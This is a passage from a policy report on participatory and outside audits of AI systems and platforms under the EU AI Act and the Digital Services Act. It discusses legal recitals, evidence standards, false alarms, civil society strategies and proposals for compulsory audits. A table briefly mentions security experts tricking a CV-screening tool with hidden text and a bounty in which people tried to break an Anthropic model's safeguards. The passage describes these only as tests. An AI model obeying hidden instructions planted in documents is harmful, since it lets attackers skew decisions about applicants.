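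Asking users to prove that a conversation took place creates a privacy problem, because someone who reports bad medical advice may have to reveal an illness. Comparing groups also requires details such as age or ethnicity. The administrator can reduce the risk by collecting only what its planned comparison needs, storing conversations separately from personal details and publishing only totals. But collecting less information about the people who report also makes the administrator easier to deceive.

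A company can avoid some of these problems by analysing conversations itself. Anthropic's Clio system groups conversations with its chatbot, Claude, by topic to find unexpected uses. This analysis doesn't depend on who chooses to report, but it doesn't show which people felt harmed, and outsiders can't repeat it.

Even an independent reporting system needs some of the company's data. The statistical tests work only if the administrator knows each group's share of all users. For vaccines, the team could estimate these shares from public statistics. A non-profit that collected complaints about ChatGPT would not know what share of users are over 65, so it couldn't tell whether 25% of reports coming from that group was a lot. It could estimate the share with a survey, or a vetted researcher could request the figure under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act.

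Many independent projects also depend on grants and close when the funding ends, according to Dai and colleagues, who mention UberCheats, a browser extension that no longer exists. A public authority could run a reporting system for longer. It could also make a company respond, which Mozilla could not do with YouTube.

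## Does either law require participatory audits, or leave room for them?

Neither law requires participatory audits, but both leave room for them. The AI Act and the DSA recommend involving users and affected people mainly in their recitals, which do not bind companies. Companies can organise such audits voluntarily, and regulators can use the results of those that outsiders carry out.

### Participation in the text of the AI Act

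Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*, compared the Act's recitals with its articles as adopted in 2024, before the Digital Omnibus. They searched the 180 recitals for words such as "stakeholder", "affected" and "consult". Twelve recitals suggest some contact between companies and the people who use a system or are affected by it. Eight suggest informing people and five suggest consulting or involving them, including one that suggests both.

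Recital 65 of the AI Act recommends that providers involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant" in choosing measures against risks. Recital 96 suggests that deployers could involve stakeholders in a fundamental rights impact assessment. But Article 9 on risk management and Article 27 on the impact assessment do not mention participation. Only Article 95, which covers voluntary codes of conduct, explicitly suggests it.

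Data protection law goes slightly further by requiring an organisation that carries out a data protection impact assessment to seek the views of the people concerned, or their representatives, "where appropriate". If a city council reused parts of that assessment in its fundamental rights impact assessment, the second assessment could include job applicants' views. But the council could decide that asking applicants was not appropriate.

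Ullstein and colleagues then looked for duties for which outsiders could supply knowledge the company lacks. They found 29 relevant passages and sorted them into five groups. The table applies each group to the CV-screening tool and adds a real project from the study. None of these projects was meant to comply with the Act.

| Duties | What people could do for the CV-screening tool | Real project |
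|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Applicants list harms the vendor may have missed, such as a penalty for parental leave | 1,000 Americans answered a survey, run with OpenAI, about the most important risks of AI |
| Data governance | Careers advisers check whether the training data include their country's qualifications | More than 400 people helped build translation data for over 30 African languages |
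| Information | Recruiters check whether the instructions tell them when to overrule a ranking | Donors, volunteers and recipients commented on a screen explaining how software allocated donated food |
| Resilience testing | Security experts try to trick the tool with hidden text in a CV | 405 people tried to break the safeguards on an Anthropic model, for rewards of up to $15,000 |
| Impact assessment | A bus drivers' union helps the council plan how to handle complaints | People in six countries discussed the possible consequences of generative AI and face recognition |

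Many of these activities would not count as participatory audits, because the participants do not set the standard. For example, Anthropic decided what counted as breaking its safeguards. Ullstein and colleagues question whether such tests are participation or outsourced technical work.

### Recital 90 of the DSA

The DSA's recommendation is more detailed. Recital 90, quoted in full in *Comments on the Draft of Commission Delegated Regulation* (Djeffal, 2023), recommends that very large services "test their assumptions with the groups most impacted by the risks" and by the measures against them. Where appropriate, they should involve representatives of their users and of other people the service may affect, as well as independent experts and civil society organisations. Suggested methods include surveys, focus groups and round tables.

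If the video platform with the endless feed planned to turn off autoplay for minors at night, for instance, it could first ask teenagers whether they would stop watching or tap on the next video.

Recitals give the lawmakers' reasons for the articles, so they are not binding. According to Ullstein and colleagues, a recital can also be a compromise on a point that lawmakers could not agree to make binding.

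Recital 90 can still have some indirect effect. Article 34, reproduced in FRA's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires companies to assess risks "diligently" but does not define diligence. The Commission could argue that a platform was not diligent if it designed a feed for teenagers without asking any of them about it. The platform could reply that it relied on published research, which the recital also recommends.

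The European Commission's audit rules strengthen the recital a little. They require the auditor to check whether the platform tested its assumptions with the groups most affected, although the platform has no express duty to do that testing. If the platform consulted nobody, the auditor should notice, but could still find that the platform complied with Article 34 and only recommend consulting people next time.

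While the audit rules were still a draft, Djeffal, a law professor in Munich, wanted the Commission to go further and require auditors who had reasonable doubts about a platform to also consider the views of the groups most affected. Djeffal gives the example of image filters that may harm girls' mental health. An auditor can examine the filter and the pictures people post, but has to talk to girls to learn how the filter affects them. Djeffal thought requiring such consultation in every audit might be disproportionate.

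### What legal weight could a participatory audit carry?

Suppose 40 teenagers test the endless feed for two weeks. They agree beforehand that more than ten diet videos in any 50 is too many, and they record their screens. The feed exceeds this limit for 12 of them.

The limit has less legal force than the recordings, even though a standard set by the participants is the defining feature of a participatory audit. The limit is evidence of what some of the people affected consider harmful, but it does not bind the platform, because Article 35 requires measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The recordings are evidence of what the feed did, whatever standard the reader applies.

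The teenagers could use their results in four ways. Only the independent audit under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act has detailed rules on evidence, so the other rows of the table are based on what a careful reader would probably expect.

| Use | Independence | Method | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the independent audit | The platform did not choose the participants or the sample | The recordings cover different ages, languages and parts of the audited period | The auditor can repeat the test with new accounts |
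| Input to the platform's risk assessment | The platform may run the test itself, but discloses who chose and paid the participants | The platform records what the teenagers said, including where they disagreed | An auditor can trace each finding to the platform's response |
| Support for a complaint | The complainants may have an interest in the outcome, but disclose it and their funding | They link each finding to a particular duty in the law | The authority can check dated recordings and follow the same steps |
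| Lead for the Commission | The group discloses any ties to the platform's competitors | The findings suggest a pattern across many users | Officials learn enough to design their own test |

An audit of a personalised feed cannot be repeated exactly, because the feed differs between users and changes each week. But a second group could follow the same procedure and check whether the feed exceeds the limit for a similar share of its members.

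Two weeks of the teenagers' recordings could not show the independent auditor how the feed behaved all year. But they might give the auditor reasonable doubts about compliance, which would be enough for the audit rules to require tests. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission and other authorities can take the audit's results into account when they supervise the platform.

The auditor could also hire the group that organised the teenagers' test. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) cites a definition from the draft audit rules under which an auditing organisation can include several bodies and their subcontractors. The group would then have better access to the platform's data, but it would become part of an audit that the platform pays for, which could weaken the teenagers' trust in the group.

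Sending the recordings to the platform could also have legal consequences, because Article 35 covers the risks the company has identified. A platform that received credible recordings could hardly claim months later that it had no reason to look into the problem.

From December 2027, a careful test by applicants could have a similar effect under the AI Act. If the test gave the vendor of a CV-screening tool reason for concern, the vendor would have to correct the tool, unless the tool is exempt.

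The duty a complaint names affects what a national coordinator can do about it. Correia de Carvalho and Griffin explain in *Who speaks and who is heard?*, a 2026 study published by the DSA Observatory, that national coordinators cannot enforce Articles 34 and 35. They can refer systemic problems to the Commission, which decides whether to investigate. If the teenagers also found that the feed's settings were hard to change, they could complain under Article 27, which national coordinators can enforce.

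Evidence probably has to meet the lowest standard when it serves as a lead for the Commission, because officials can investigate for themselves. In February 2024, four civil society organisations complained that LinkedIn was letting advertisers target people based on sensitive data. The Commission sent LinkedIn a request for information less than three weeks later.

Even so, an interviewee from a digital rights organisation told Correia de Carvalho and Griffin that the Commission does not want "anecdotal evidence". Officials might see a report about 12 teenagers in one city as anecdotal, but they would find it harder to dismiss similar results from groups in five countries.

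### False alarms

An audit in which each participant sets her own standard is prone to false alarms. Suppose 20 applicants each test the CV-screening tool for a different kind of unfairness, and the tool is fair on all 20 counts. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The vendor could reasonably say that one failure out of 20 does not prove the tool is unfair.

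The group could require stronger evidence for each test. If each test had a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, the overall chance of a false alarm would fall to about 5%. Real unfairness would then be harder to detect, so the applicants would need more CVs. They could also repeat only the failed tests with new CVs.

Hartmann and colleagues discuss a related worry, that outside auditors could choose whichever measure makes a system look harmful. They reply that other researchers could quickly check the result. Such checks work only if the auditors publish all their tests, including those that found no harm, and if other researchers can get access to the system. Access is a problem for hiring tools, because the AI Act gives outside researchers no right to it.

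### How civil society groups try to influence platforms

Correia de Carvalho and Griffin studied how outsiders use the room the DSA leaves them. In April 2025, they held a one-day workshop in Paris with 14 people, including digital rights campaigners, researchers, a journalist and an organiser of content moderators. They also conducted 21 interviews, three of them with workshop participants. They focused on online hate speech, abuse and harassment to make the discussion concrete.

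The participants described six main strategies:

- carrying out and publishing research;
- lobbying platforms;
- lobbying regulators and policymakers;
- bringing court cases meant to change more than the individual dispute;
- submitting complaints to regulators;
- campaigning in public and through the media.

They thought lobbying platforms was the least useful approach. Those who had closely followed the first risk assessments generally thought that companies had consulted outsiders very little, and mostly as "box-checking". The staff companies sent to meetings were often junior or from public relations, and could say little about how the company managed risks. Some safety staff were sympathetic but lacked the authority to change anything. Companies also accepted research but never told the researchers whether they had used it.

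Some participants thought platforms had become less responsive since the DSA took effect. Companies may fear that anything they share could help the Commission prove a breach. The participants also blamed political changes in the United States, where the second Trump administration opposes the moderation of alleged disinformation and hate speech. At least one organisation had moved resources from lobbying companies to more confrontational methods, such as court cases. Others still found meetings useful for learning about a platform's policies.

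Correia de Carvalho and Griffin's study is small, and it covers people who try to influence platforms and have reason to be frustrated when they fail. They did not interview the companies, which might describe changes that outsiders never heard about. But reviews of the published risk assessments also found no traceable sign that outside advice had changed a safety measure.

Many participants considered court cases one of the most promising strategies, even though legal experts generally agree that nobody can enforce Articles 34 and 35 directly in court. Claimants can instead rely on more precise duties. The Dutch organisation Bits of Freedom, for example, won an order requiring Meta to let people in the Netherlands make a chronological feed their default on Facebook and Instagram. A participatory audit could help in such a case by showing whether ordinary users can find a setting and whether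 the app keeps their choice. Court cases cost money, however, and losing one could set a campaign back.

Regulators were more receptive than companies, but not equally to everyone. Well-funded organisations with contacts in Brussels found it easier to reach the Commission, especially if they worked on its existing priorities. Representatives of content moderators said they were not usually invited to relevant consultations, although moderators know how platforms apply their rules in practice. Language and travel costs also kept some groups away.

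These inequalities would affect participatory audits too. One interviewee said that workshops with users and affected communities take a lot of resources and are hard to fund. If only established organisations can afford to run an audit, the standards may reflect their priorities more than those of the people most affected.

### Should outside audits be compulsory?

Berendt, a computer scientist, and Hartmann, a researcher on audits, helped write two prominent proposals for more outside audits. Neither proposal would require participatory audits.

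In their Weizenbaum Institute position paper *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) call for compulsory third-party audits of all high-risk systems, both before and after they go on the market. They point out that Article 43(6) of the AI Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, without a new law. For participatory audits, they want only publicly funded pilots, and national promotion of their use on systems that are not high-risk but still affect society.

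Hartmann and colleagues want the AI Act to give researchers and civil society access to high-risk systems, and they want the DSA's data access to cover investigative journalists and more civil society organisations. They also suggest funding or tax benefits for companies that volunteer for an outside audit. They use "third-party auditor" to mean one that has no contract with the company that developed the system. Berendt and colleagues also count accredited testing bodies as third-party auditors, provided that no dependency compromises their impartiality.

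Both papers argue that outsiders have found harms that internal checks missed. In Rotterdam, journalists showed that software for detecting welfare fraud was unfair to poor people and immigrants. The Gender Shades study found that commercial face analysis software worked worse for Black women, a disparity that an official American test had not measured. Several companies then improved their products.

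Berendt and colleagues also give a weaker example. They say the hiring software company Workday was found to disadvantage people by race, age and disability, but the report they cite says only that a court let a collective age discrimination claim move to the next stage.

These cases support giving independent outsiders access more clearly than they support requiring audits by professional firms. In Hartmann and colleagues' account of Wirecard, a German payments company, professional auditors checked the company several times, but journalists exposed its fraud. A compulsory audit of hiring tools could have the same weakness as the DSA's audits if each vendor chose and paid its auditor. Two of the nine people who wrote the Weizenbaum paper also work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that might gain business from the proposal.

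Companies may object that outside auditors could reveal trade secrets. Hartmann and colleagues reply that confidentiality agreements and secure access can limit this risk, as they do in finance. They also accept that some outsiders lack the technical knowledge to examine a system thoroughly, which is one reason to combine outsiders' work with professional audits.

If the law required participatory audits, regulators could make a vendor invite applicants, but they could not make those applicants care about the vendor's product. If too few volunteered, the vendor might fill the places with its own customers' staff and still meet a badly written requirement. Funding pilots first would show how to recruit people fairly, although most companies would be free to do nothing in the meantime.

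### Display and unpaid work

Critics of participation worry that companies will use it to look accountable without giving up any control. The American policy scholar Sherry Arnstein addressed a similar concern in 1969 with her "ladder" of citizen participation. At the bottom, officials manipulate people. In the middle, they inform and consult people, which Arnstein called tokenism because people can speak but cannot make officials act. Citizens share or hold power only at the top. Most of the AI Act's participation consists of informing people, and recital 90 of the DSA mainly recommends consulting them, so both would be in the middle.

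Informing and consulting people may still be useful. Ullstein and colleagues cite the argument that published information lets people check together whether an organisation keeps its promises. For example, a parent who knows that a platform offers a break reminder can find out whether her son ever sees it. But people can't do this with much of what the AI Act requires companies to document, because it goes only to authorities or business customers.

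Participation can also be unpaid work for the company. Applicants who find a fault in the CV-screening tool save the vendor the cost of finding it but get no share of the profit. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, has argued that outside audits shift responsibility from companies to researchers and affected communities, who may lack the resources to do them well. Hartmann and colleagues answer that such audits should add to companies' own checks and regulators' inspections, and that they need proper funding.

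A very large service could easily afford to pay participants. The fees in the Glasgow search study came to only £840, though organisers and software cost more. It is harder to ensure that the company listens. A fair test of whether participation is just for show is whether participants can publish findings that the company dislikes, and whether the company has to answer them. The DSA gives professional auditors something close to this, because a company must justify rejecting their recommendations, but neither law gives participants such a right.

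### Leaving the methods to companies and standards bodies

The alternative is to let companies choose their own methods, guided by technical standards. Developers know their systems best and can examine parts that outsiders cannot see. Self-assessment also puts the work on the company that profits from the system. Standards set out what is expected of companies, and experts can adapt them to different products more easily than lawmakers can amend an act. A duty to hold workshops might suit a hiring tool but add little for software that monitors a power station.

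Berendt and colleagues reply that many choices in these standards are not technical. For example, deciding how large a gap a hiring tool may produce between men and women is partly a question of fairness, and the applicants have no vote on it. Large companies dominate the standards committees because they can afford to send experts. Civil society groups can comment and make proposals but often have only observer status. The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, before the Act's provisions on balanced participation existed.

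Hartmann and colleagues add that companies can learn to meet a standard without achieving its purpose. If a standard limited the gap between men's and women's rankings, a vendor could adjust the rankings to comply and still penalise everyone who had taken parental leave. Outsiders who are free to ask a different question are more likely to notice that penalty.

Ullstein and colleagues recommend building incentives for participation into the standards still in development. If the risk management standard required vendors to test their assumptions with affected people, following it would still be voluntary, but the legal presumption of compliance would give most vendors a strong reason to do so. Whoever wrote the standard would still have to prevent token consultation, for instance by requiring vendors to record what people said and what changed as a result.

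The Commission could also encourage participation through its draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments, which is still open for comments. The template could include a question about which affected people the deployer consulted and what they said. This would not create a duty to consult anyone, but a city council that had consulted no applicants would have to report that to the authority.
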